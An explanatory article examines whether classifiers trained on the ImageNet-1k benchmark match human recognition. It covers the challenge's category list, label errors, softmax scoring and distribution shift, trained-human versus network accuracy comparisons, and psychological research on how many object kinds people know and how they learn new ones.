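# Can models trained on one fixed benchmark match the range of categories and contexts that people recognise?

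## What did the ImageNet challenge ask, and what does "narrow" mean here?

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million photographs, sorted into 21,841 categories by what they show. A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li presented it in 2009. From 2010 to 2017 an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used part of it to compare computer programs that name the objects in photographs. The contest became the standard measure of progress in image recognition. In 2015 the winning program made errors on 3.57% of the test images, while a trained person had made errors on an estimated 5.1%. Olga Russakovsky, one of the organisers, pointed out that the contest covered only a thousand categories and that people can recognise many more.

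### The thousand categories

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges them in a tree, with "dog" below "mammal" and the breeds below "dog". The aim was to illustrate most English nouns. For the contest, the organisers fixed a list of 1,000 categories, under 5% of ImageNet's total.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the list of categories. In the first year they picked categories at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 entries, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", because it was unclear where in the picture the object began and ended. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. That brought the number of breeds to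 120 (the figure of 90 given in some accounts covers only those added that year), and the list has not changed since.

The challenge's categories are an odd selection. Nearly one in eight is a breed of dog, but there is no general "dog" category, so a program can only label a dog by breed. About 60 more are bird species, according to *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017). The list includes zebra and daisy but not giraffe or rose, and its only categories for people are ballplayer, groom and scuba diver. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) counted 93 mammals and 27 insects among the wildlife categories, although scientists know of about a million insect species and some six thousand mammal species.

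The organisers describe the categories as non-overlapping in the sense that no category on the list sits above another in the ImageNet tree, but many overlap in ordinary language. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that the list has both "tusker" and two kinds of elephant, both "tub" and "bathtub", and both "laptop" and "notebook". They found 151 categories with problems of this sort, in some cases because one object is part of the other (a space bar and a keyboard) or nearly always appears beside it (a microphone and a stage).

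### Where the photographs and labels came from

For each category, the organisers typed its WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. Each query returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures, so the organisers also ran queries that added a broader WordNet term ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a batch of pictures with the definition of one category and marked the pictures that contained it. Several workers voted on each picture, with more workers for hard categories such as "Burmese cat" than for easy ones such as "cat".

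This produced 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers call the training and validation sets together ImageNet-1k, and they usually report scores on the validation set because the organisers kept the test labels secret.

Every image carries one label, even when it shows several things, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) say in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label typically reflects the search query used to find the picture, and often doesn't name the most prominent object. They rechecked the validation set with trained annotators and concluded that about 12% of the labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images fit more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing on the list of categories.

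The organisers themselves estimated a much lower error rate. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five mistakes, which means 99.7% were correct. Some of the gap probably arose because the workers had to say whether a picture fitted one given name, without seeing the alternatives. Someone who knows little about ferrets will accept a pet ferret as a "black-footed ferret". An expert who checked that category for Kisel and colleagues found that only one of its 50 validation images showed the right species. The new count has weaknesses too, because its annotators were not wildlife specialists and saw suggestions from models as they worked. Still, they checked the images much more thoroughly than anyone had before, so the higher error rate seems more believable.

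### How a fixed-list classifier answers

The programs that won the contest from 2012 on were neural networks, and all of them produce an answer in roughly the same way. The network turns the pixels of an image *x* through many layers of arithmetic into a list of numbers called features, written $h(x)$. Nobody chooses these features by hand. They might respond to fur, or to a curved edge, or to something that has no name, and training settles which. A last layer then computes one score for each category *k*, by multiplying every feature by a weight that belongs to that category and adding up the results:

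$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is the category's set of weights and $b_k$ is a constant. A formula called softmax converts the 1,000 scores into 1,000 probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

Training begins with random weights. For each training image, the computer calculates the penalty $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label *y*. It then slightly adjusts all the weights, in the features as well as the last layer, to reduce the penalty. After many passes through the 1.28 million images, the network usually gives most of its probability to the correct label.

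Softmax makes the probabilities of the thousand categories add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". It also depends only on the differences between scores. With three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities, although every category scores much lower. A network of this kind is a fixed-list classifier, which means it labels every picture with one of the names it was trained on.

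There are two common ways to mark the answers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the category with the highest probability matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts an image as correct if the label is anywhere among the five most probable categories. The organisers introduced the five guesses because of the single labels. If a picture shows a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry", a program has no way of knowing which of the two it should name, and five guesses let it name both. In their notation, image *i* has the label $C_i$ and the program returns guesses $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$. The error on *N* images is

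$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where *d* is 0 if the guess equals the label and 1 otherwise. The 3.57% and the 5.1% are both top-5 errors. Today researchers mostly report top-1, which Volkov and colleagues call the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

### What a test score measures

A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise its training images, so researchers score it on images that played no part in training. This held-out test works like an opinion poll. If the test images are a random sample from some source, the share the network gets right is a good estimate of the share it would get right on everything from that source. With 50,000 test images and 95% accuracy, the standard error is only about a tenth of a percentage point.

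A score on ImageNet doesn't measure how well a network recognises kinds of pictures that nobody sampled. The dataset contains pictures that people chose to put online, that a search engine returned for the name of the category, and that a majority of workers accepted as showing it. A network could score well by learning patterns that hold in pictures like these but not in others.

Even within the contest, the training images do not perfectly match the validation images. The training images came from the existing database, and the organisers collected the validation and test images up to three years later by the same procedure. Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, while the validation images are all kayaks. In the "planetarium" category, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires.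 The researchers also tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written names. It recognised 48% of the "canoe" validation images under that name and 100% of them when the name was changed to "kayak". If the same people using the same procedure can collect images that differ this much in some categories, a different procedure may well produce larger differences.

The general name for a systematic difference between training images and test images is distribution shift. The literature divides it into two main kinds. In a covariate shift the images change and the categories stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it with probabilities. Write $P(X)$ for how often each sort of image occurs and $P(Y \mid X)$ for the probability of each label given the image. Then a covariate shift means

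$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$$

A pencil sketch of a zebra, for example, should still be labelled "zebra", even though sketches are rare in the training set. In a semantic shift, the categories themselves are new, as when someone shows the network a giraffe and it wasn't trained on giraffes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a system shown a bicycle, a category it hasn't learned, with one shown familiar categories at night.

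Covariate and semantic shifts call for different tests. After a covariate shift, the list still contains a correct answer, so researchers can measure how far accuracy falls. After a semantic shift it doesn't, and every answer from a fixed-list classifier is wrong. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes making no prediction as the best a model can do in that case, so the test is whether the model abstains when it should.

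The kind of shift depends on the list of categories, because whoever drew it up partly decided what counts as an object and what counts as context. Snow is not among the thousand categories in ImageNet-1k, so a husky on sand instead of snow is the same category against a new background. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that the full database does have categories for snow and beach. A model trained on all of it would have to treat them as things to recognise.

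### Russakovsky's reply, taken apart

Russakovsky's 2015 reply is usually reported in one sentence: the challenge covers only 1,000 categories, whereas people can recognise more and, unlike the programs, can also judge the context of an image. That sentence contains several claims, and different experiments bear on each.

"Narrow" can refer to the number of categories. If the benchmark is narrow in this sense, people should know far more kinds of things than its list holds, and a classifier should make errors when shown something unlisted. In 1987, the psychologist Irving Biederman estimated that people know about 30,000 kinds. A longer list would only partly solve the problem. A network trained on all 21,841 ImageNet categories would have about 22 times as many labels to choose from, but it would still have to pick one of them for every picture.

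The networks did use context, so the claim about context is false if it means that they ignored everything except the object. Russakovsky and colleagues, who organised the challenge, took the best score that any entry had reached in each category and compared categories by the object's size in real life. Classification accuracy was 96.4% for very large things, such as mosques and boathouses. When programs also had to draw a box around the object, accuracy on them fell to 73.4%, the lowest of any size group. The organisers concluded that such things tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a program name them but not locate them. People seem to use context differently. For example, someone who sees a few barely visible feathers next to a hand will infer that the hand is holding a quill. To test the claim, researchers have to change the surroundings, leave the object alone,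 and see whether people and networks respond in the same way.

Stability under changed conditions isn't in the sentence as reported, but it belongs here because context includes the circumstances in which an object appears. A network that has learned to recognise zebras only from the kind of photograph found in ImageNet recognises them in fewer circumstances than its score suggests. There was already a hint of this in 2014, when nearly a fifth of the mistakes that the organisers found in that year's winning program involved photographs with colour filters or abstract depictions such as sketches and statues. Researchers can test for this stability by keeping the thousand categories and changing the pictures.

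"Narrow" could describe the set of categories a network can recognise, its use of an object's surroundings, or the range of pictures it can classify correctly. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a network might do well on unusual pictures of familiar objects but fail on a category it wasn't trained to recognise, such as giraffes, or the reverse.

The reply was also about a particular kind of program, one trained only on the images that the organisers supplied. The rules required this until 2013, and in 2014 the organisers opened a separate track for outside data. Models can also be built in other ways. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested models that take an image and answer in free text, and in one set-up the model received no list of categories. Even if models like these turn out to recognise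 as many things as people do, that would not refute Russakovsky's objection, because they did not learn from one fixed benchmark. To refute it, someone would have to train a model on ImageNet-1k alone and show that it matches people outside the thousand categories as well as within them.

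## Were the models more accurate than people on the thousand categories?

In 2015, models beat the human error rate of 5.1% under the contest's scoring method, but that rate came from one person tested on 1,500 images. In 2020, other researchers corrected the labels and tested five trained people. All five did better than the models of early 2015, and three scored higher than the best model of 2020.

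### How the organisers measured a person

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed one test image next to a list of all 1,000 categories. The list followed the ImageNet tree, so related categories, such as motor vehicles, appeared together. Each name had a row of 13 example pictures from the training set. The annotator could scroll or search the list and then clicked on five categories, so the answers could be given a top-5 score like the programs'.

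Untrained people found it extremely hard to label images with the thousand categories, mainly because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. So the organisers relied on two people who practised first. One labelled 1,500 test images after practising on 500 images, and the other labelled 258 after practising on 100. They took about a minute per image on average, although identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several.

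The first annotator got 76 of the 1,500 images wrong, or 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, got 102 of the same images wrong, or 6.8%. If the two were equally accurate, the annotator would have had a lead this large only about 2% of the time. The second annotator's error rate was 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the images that annotator labelled. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the correct category. The organisers put the difference between the annotators down to practice, which is plausible, but with only two people it is hard to separate practice from talent.

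People with no practice do worse still. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task with a similar interface. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. This was an informal test among friends, with no time limit, so the numbers are rough. But AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, already had a lower error rate (15.3%) than the median person here (19%). AI Impacts also point out that nobody knows how well a really talented and practised person would do, because labelling ImageNet isn't a popular activity.

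### What the annotator and the program got wrong

The organisers sorted the errors on the 1,500 images by cause. The table leaves out some rarer causes, such as extreme close-ups and rotated pictures.

| Cause | First annotator (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar kinds, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Annotator did not think of the category | 18 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
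| Wrong label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Colour filter on the photograph | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

The annotator and GoogLeNet mostly made mistakes on different images. Both got 30 of the 1,500 images wrong, GoogLeNet alone missed another 72, and the annotator alone missed another 46.

Some of the human errors have little to do with vision. Eighteen happened because the annotator didn't remember what was on the list. Another four happened because the annotator had only 13 examples of each category. If all 13 pictures of a kelpie show a black dog, for example, the annotator may reject a brown one. Without those 22 errors, the annotator's error rate would have been 3.6%.

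### The 2015 crossing

In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), to their knowledge the first result to surpass the human 5.1%. They had changed how a network's starting weights are chosen and let the network learn part of the function that each unit applies to its input. Later that year, the same researchers won the contest with ResNet, a network of 152 layers. The slides for *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) show that the lowest error in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, and then to 3.57% with ResNet.

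The February model's lead was too small to show that it was more accurate than the annotator. The annotator made 76 errors in 1,500 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2% for the annotator's error rate, and the model's 4.94% is well inside it. ResNet's 3.57% is below the interval, so ResNet probably was more accurate than this annotator at guessing the contest's labels.

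That interval accounts only for chance variation in which images the annotator was given, not for the choice of annotator, and the two people the organisers tested differed by seven percentage points. A comparison with one annotator can show that a program beat that person, after that much practice, under that scoring rule, but not how the program compares with a typical person (who would do much worse) or with the best that people can do.

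ResNet's winning entry also combined the answers of several networks, while the annotator worked alone. Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but five. That would be an error rate of 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. This count favours the pair, because it allows them up to ten guesses per image and always credits the better answer. But it suggests that people could also gain from pooling their answers.

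### What wrong and multiple labels do to a score

All of these error rates are measured against the contest's labels, some of which are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared them with ReImageNet, a new set of labels that Volkov and colleagues made for the validation images. Guo set aside the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure and found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Another 30% of images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so only about six in ten show a single object with the right label.

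These labels are also open to question. An earlier relabelling from 2020, known as ReaL, marks 15.7% of the original labels as wrong, and Guo found that the two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

Part of the problem is that the workers originally judged whether a picture fit one given name. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people the same question about 10,000 validation images, but with several possible categories for each image. For nearly 40% of the images, people accepted another category at least as often as the official label. When new annotators saw the candidate names together and had to choose one for the main object, they settled on far fewer names, but their choice still matched the official label only about 80% of the time.

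Bad labels can lower a program's score by making correct answers count as wrong. More than a fifth of the images that Tsipras and colleagues checked showed objects from two or more categories. On those images, the top-1 accuracy of every network they tested dropped by more than ten points. The drop almost disappeared when they accepted the name of any object in the picture as correct.

Bad labels can also raise a score, because a network can learn which label a picture is likely to have. For nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, most people chose a main object other than the labelled one. The networks still predicted the label much more often than if they had named one of the objects at random. For example, a picture labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) usually also shows a military uniform, which people tend to pick as the main object. A network can learn from the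 training images that such pictures are labelled "pickelhaube".

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues measured this effect in some categories in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They made the ReaL labels by having six networks propose names for each image and, where the proposals differed from the official label, asking five people whether each name applied. Of the pictures that show a desktop computer, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A program that recognised everything in these pictures and named one of the objects at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the strongest networks matched it 71% of the time. They had learned something about how ImageNet's pictures got their labels, which doesn't help in recognising computers elsewhere.

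Beyer and colleagues also scored the official labels as if they were a model's predictions. The labels got 90.02% under ReaL, and two networks from around 2020 got slightly more, at 90.54% and 90.55%. By that point, higher accuracy on the official labels was a weaker sign of better recognition. One extra point of official accuracy went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

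Labelling errors also affect the 2015 comparison, in which ResNet's error rate fell below the human annotator's. If about 12% of the test labels are wrong, as in the validation set, ResNet's 3.57% error means it must have included the wrong label in its five guesses for at least two-thirds of the mislabelled images. The human annotator must have done so for more than half. This is plausible because a wrong label is often closely related to the right one, and five guesses can include both. The organisers' own check suggested that far fewer labels were wrong, so the share in the test set is uncertain. But the gap between the person and ResNet is only 1.5 percentage points, and the share of wrong labels could easily be several times larger.

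### Five trained people on corrected labels

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) made the most careful comparison, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They corrected the labels, trained the participants for longer, and tested five people instead of one or two. All five were co-authors, identified in the paper as A to E.

In the first stage, A, B and C gathered the top guesses of 72 networks for 40,683 images. About half of the images came from the ImageNet validation set and the rest from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers built by closely following the original procedure. Over three months, the three of them judged each of the 182,597 different guesses right or wrong. An image could have any number of correct labels, and 18.2% of the validation images had more than one. They then gave each program or person one guess per image and counted it as correct if it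 matched any of these labels. They call this multi-label accuracy. For the typical network, it was 8.9 points higher than top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5. Allowing five guesses is too lenient for some categories. For example, a program can be right about any turtle on the list by guessing all five kinds.

The training dealt with the main weaknesses of the earlier human test. The five labellers practised on validation images kept out of the final test, and did exercises with immediate feedback on dogs, monkeys, insects and other hard groups. They wrote a guide with detailed entries for 431 categories and got help from a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. During the final test they could look at this guide and at 100 training images per category, up from 13 in the earlier test. Each of them labelled 2,000 images in random order, half from each test set. Most images took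 less than a minute, though one took 40 minutes.

The table compares the people with the two strongest networks the paper reports in detail. FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram pictures as well as ImageNet, while AdvProp was trained without the Instagram pictures. The last two columns cover only the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

| Multi-label accuracy (%) | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
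|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original images, the best people and the best network were close. Three of the five people scored higher than FixRes. According to a statistical test, a difference as large as E's lead would occur 3.7% of the time if E and FixRes were equally accurate. That figure doesn't allow for E being the best of five, so it is weak evidence that E was better. Shankar and colleagues describe the latest models of 2020 as on par with their best labeller. They say much more firmly that all five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when the claims of superhuman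 accuracy first appeared.

AdvProp is a better test than FixRes of what a model can learn from one fixed benchmark, because FixRes was also trained on many other pictures. Four of the five people were more accurate than AdvProp.

The result was clearer on ImageNetV2, where even the least accurate labeller beat every network. Each person's accuracy on the two test sets differed by less than one point, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. This suggests that the new pictures were not simply harder, since people should then have lost accuracy too. The labellers had trained only on images from the original validation set, so they had no special preparation for ImageNetV2.

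This test has its own weakness, because the people who took it also decided the right answers. A, B and C saw the test images and their labels during the first stage. They then stayed away from the data for six months to forget them, and D and E, who had never seen the images, still scored higher than the best network. After the test, the five reviewed all the new answers, mixed with guesses from networks, without knowing which were theirs. This removed the temptation to favour their own answers, but any mistakes the whole group shared, for instance about a breed of dog, would still count in the people's favour.

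### Where people lost and where they were ahead

People make most of their errors on animals. All five labellers misclassified the same ten of the 2,000 images, nine of which showed dogs and one a monkey. Leaving out the 118 dog categories raised the people's accuracy on the original images by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and the best network's by only 0.6. Without dogs, four of the five people were more accurate than FixRes on those images. Few people need to tell 118 breeds apart, and the first annotator in 2014 also had trouble doing so, even with five guesses allowed.

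People also lose points by forgetting which categories are on the list. This was the most common problem for beginners, and the labellers in 2020 needed a search tool and weeks of practice to overcome it. These errors reflect limits of memory, because most people who forget that "space bar" is a permitted answer would still recognise a space bar.

People were well ahead on objects. The best labeller got 99.1% right on the original images, against 95.0% for the best network. On ImageNetV2 the figures were 99.8% and 89.1%. Of the 27 images that all 72 networks got wrong, 19 showed objects, including everyday ones such as a cup and a nail. The labellers typically settled about three-quarters of images within a minute. On those images, each person got between 97% and 100% right on both test sets, so people usually knew when an image was difficult for them.

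These results only cover networks up to early 2020. Volkov and colleagues have scored ten newer models on their own corrected labels, and the best, EVA-02, got 91.4%. On pictures with one object and a correct original label, it got 96.9%. They don't give a score for people, and it would be a mistake to compare their numbers with labeller E's 97.3%, because accuracy depends heavily on who corrected the labels. FixRes got 95.5% in the test by Shankar and colleagues, while what appears to be the same network got 89.7% under the ReaL labels.

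Volkov and colleagues provide the closest thing to a newer comparison, though it is small. They report that when GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, disagreed with trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. This figure covers only the disagreements, so it doesn't give the overall accuracy of GPT-4o or the annotators.

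## How many kinds of things can people recognise, and how do they add new ones?

Most people probably have everyday names for between one and three thousand kinds of object that they can recognise by sight. The often-quoted figure of 30,000 is for differently shaped objects, many of which share a name, so comparing it with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k is misleading. People know more kinds of things than those 1,000 categories, and they learn new ones easily, sometimes after seeing a single example.

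### Where the figure of 30,000 comes from

The estimate was a by-product of a theory of vision. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise an object by dividing it into simple solid parts, such as blocks, cylinders and cones, and noticing how the parts join. For example, a cup is a cylinder with an arc on its side, while a pail has the arc on top. He argued that 36 kinds of part, which he called geons, would be enough to represent the objects people can tell apart, and he needed to know how many such objects there are to check this.

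He started with names and drew on three sources. Linguists and psychologists gave him guesses of 300 to 1,000 categories of concrete object. The average six-year-old can name most of the objects around them with a vocabulary of under 10,000 words, and about a tenth of those words are nouns for concrete, countable things. The source he trusted most was a sample of 30 pages from a Webster's dictionary. He counted the nouns for objects that people can readily identify, leaving out any that were just a kind of something else. "Wood thrush" didn't count, because people can't easily tell one from a sparrow, but "penguin" and "ostrich" did. He found an average of 1.4 such nouns per page, and the dictionary had about 1,200 pages:

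$$1.4 \times 1{,}200 = 1{,}680$$

Biederman gives this as 1,600 in a footnote and as "less than 1,500" in the main text. He then doubled 1,500 to 3,000, to allow for errors and for categories that only some people have. Finally, he multiplied by ten, because objects with the same name can have different arrangements of parts:

$$3{,}000 \times 10 = 30{,}000$$

Only the first step rests on a count, and the count was small. He found an average of 1.4 nouns per page on 30 pages, or about 42 nouns. If such nouns are scattered at random through the dictionary, a sample of this size is compatible with a total of about 1,200 to 2,300. The count also depends on one person's judgement of what is readily identifiable.

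The multiplier of ten is a guess, and Biederman calls it liberal. He says almost all natural categories, such as giraffes, have only one or a few arrangements of parts. Cups have a few, and lamps perhaps 15 or more. If the average were three arrangements and he hadn't doubled the number of names, the total would be about 5,000.

He had good reason to estimate high, because his theory needed geons to represent more objects than people know, and a higher estimate made that test harder. The theory still passed easily. He calculated that two geons can form 74,649 different objects and three can form 154 million, so it didn't matter for his purposes if 30,000 was several times too high.

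Biederman also checked the total against how fast people learn. Someone who knows 30,000 objects at age 18 must have learned about 4.5 a day, which is close to the fastest rate at which young children learn words. A six-year-old who knew them all would have had to learn 13.5 a day. He concluded that 30,000 was somewhat generous. The check is rough because a child can learn to recognise a new shape of lamp without learning a word for it.

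In other ways, the estimate is too low. It covers only objects with definite boundaries, so it leaves out sand, water and snow. It also leaves out the thousands of individual faces that people can recognise, because Biederman suspected that people recognise faces more slowly than objects and by different means.

Biederman's 30,000 and ImageNet's 1,000 are counts of different things, which is the main problem with comparing them. Biederman would count ten shapes of lamp as ten objects. A classifier that correctly labels all ten as "lamp" also handles ten shapes, but we would say it knows one category. It is fairer to compare ImageNet's 1,000 categories with Biederman's number of names, which is 1,500 before the doubling and 3,000 after it.

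### A count based on what people call things

Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) counted more systematically in *THINGS*. They wanted a representative set of objects for experiments on vision and memory, so they started from a large list of English words and narrowed it down in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Words and two-word expressions rated for how concrete they are | about 40,000 |
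| Nouns rated at least 4 out of 5 | 8,671 |
| After removing unsuitable nouns by hand | 3,397 |
| After merging synonyms and separating different meanings | 3,228 |
| After testing which names people use | 1,854 |

For the last stage, the researchers chose one photograph for each of the 3,228 concepts and had ten people type what it showed, with ten more for the unclear cases. They dropped 1,374 concepts. For 706 of these, people used a broader name, such as "bird" for a blue jay. For another 630, people gave inconsistent answers, and for the remaining 38, they named the whole object when the concept was one of its parts.

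The count of 1,854 is close to Biederman's 1,680, which gives some support to a figure in the low thousands. But the match is partly luck, because the two counts followed different rules. Hebart and colleagues removed many things that people can recognise, including gardens, doctors, beaks, newspapers and the moon, because they didn't suit a database of object photographs. They say that their list isn't complete, and *THINGSplus*, a later extension of the database, calls the scope of possible object categories "endless". On the other hand, their test was lenient enough that a concept could stay on the list even if only three people in ten used its name, so one person might not produce all 1,854.

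People gave 706 of the concepts a broader name. Someone who calls a blue jay a bird has recognised it, but not as a blue jay. Whether blue jays count as a separate category or as part of a larger one depends on how specific a name we ask for.

### The basic level

People are consistent in how specifically they name things. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, showed students pictures of 54 objects and asked them to write down the names. Of about 1,620 answers, 1,595 were names like "chair", 14 were more specific ("kitchen chair"), and one was more general ("furniture"). Students used names like "chair" even when their packet contained two kinds of chair, so that the name didn't distinguish them. The researchers call this middle level the basic level.

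Their explanation starts from the fact that attributes come in clusters. Things with feathers usually have wings, and things with fur usually don't. An attribute *x* is a good cue to a category *c* if most things with that attribute belong to the category, which means that the probability $P(c \mid x)$ is high. Rosch and colleagues add up these probabilities over the attributes of the category:

$$V(c) = \sum_x P(c \mid x)$$

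"Furniture" scores low because pieces of furniture have few attributes in common. "Kitchen chair" scores low because other chairs also have legs, a seat and a back, so these are poor evidence that something is a *kitchen* chair. "Chair" scores higher than either because chairs share many attributes that other objects mostly lack. The hypothesis is that this total is greatest at the basic level.

To test the idea, the researchers first gave 200 students the names of objects and asked them to list the objects' attributes. They counted the attributes listed by at least six of the 20 students given each name, and seven judges then checked the lists. In a second experiment, students described the movements they would make when using each object. In a later one, students heard a name, saw a picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched.

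| Measure | General name | Basic-level name | Specific name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared attributes, furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Shared movements, furniture | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Time to confirm a correct name, all objects (milliseconds) | 591 | 535 | 659 |

"Chair" gives people much more information about an object than "furniture" does, but "kitchen chair" adds very little more. People are also fastest at confirming an object's basic-level name, such as "chair".

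Shape follows the same pattern, in that chairs seem to share a typical shape but furniture as a whole does not. Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of objects from photographs and averaged them in pairs. When both outlines came from the same basic category, such as two chairs, students named the average correctly 78% of the time. When the outlines came from different kinds of furniture, or of clothing or vehicles, students identified the broader group no better than chance, unless they could still make out one of the original objects.

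For living things, the students' basic level was "tree", "fish" and "bird", not "maple", "trout" and "sparrow", as the researchers had expected from work by anthropologists. This was partly because the students didn't know the more specific kinds well. When they had to choose which of two pictures matched a more specific name, they confused oaks with maples and made mistakes on all the fish, although they got the birds right.

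### Why there is no single number

One of the students had worked as an aeroplane mechanic. He listed far more attributes of aeroplanes than the others did, and he pictured them from underneath, with their engines, instead of from the side or above. Rosch and colleagues suggested that knowledge can change which categories a person finds most natural.

In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) asked 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience, to name pictures of common objects as quickly as possible. A few of the pictures showed dogs or birds. The birdwatchers gave the specific name, such as "robin", for 74% of the birds, and the dog experts gave the breed for 40% of the dogs. Outside their own field, both groups behaved like non-experts and used specific names only 21% of the time.

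The experts were also faster with specific names in their own field. Birdwatchers took 635 milliseconds to confirm that a picture showed a particular bird, such as a robin, and 616 to confirm that it showed a bird, a negligible difference. With dogs, they took 731 milliseconds to confirm the breed and 638 to confirm "dog". Tanaka and Taylor conclude that experts can recognise the specific category as easily as the basic one. They don't conclude that the basic level moves, because robins and crows share a general bird shape whoever looks at them.

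Expertise can be very narrow. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that someone who owns a collie may recognise collies at once but call every other breed "dog". Expertise also varies between cultures. Tanaka and Taylor cite research on the Tzeltal Maya, farmers in Mexico, who commonly use a specific name such as "oak" where an American student would say "tree".

The number of categories people can recognise therefore depends on the level of naming and on whose knowledge we count. The size of ImageNet-1k also depends on the level of naming. Merging its 120 dog breeds into a single "dog" category would shrink the list from 1,000 categories to 881 without removing a picture. A person without special interests knows more categories at the basic level than the list contains, but most people know far fewer than 120 dog breeds.

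The edges of categories are also unclear, so the kinds of things people recognise can't be counted exactly. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 college students decided whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category, then repeated the task in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. But on borderline cases such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

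No one person can recognise nearly as many things as people can collectively. Birdwatchers, mechanics and botanists each add names that the others lack. A claim that "people" recognise far more than a thousand kinds of things can therefore be about one person or about everyone combined, and the two are easily confused. One person's list of everyday names may be only two or three times as long as ImageNet-1k's. The full ImageNet database, with its 21,841 categories, almost certainly contains more than most people could name from pictures.

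### Learning a new category from one example

A longer list of categories would not be enough to make a fixed-list classifier match people, because people can also add new categories, often from a single example. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1k can only choose among its 1,000 categories until someone adds another and trains the network on examples of it. ImageNet-1k has hundreds of examples per category.

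In the best-known measurement, from 2015, the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested people on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. The characters came from a collection of 1,623 from 50 alphabets, with each character copied by 20 people. Participants saw one copy of a new character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from the same alphabet. They chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for guessing.

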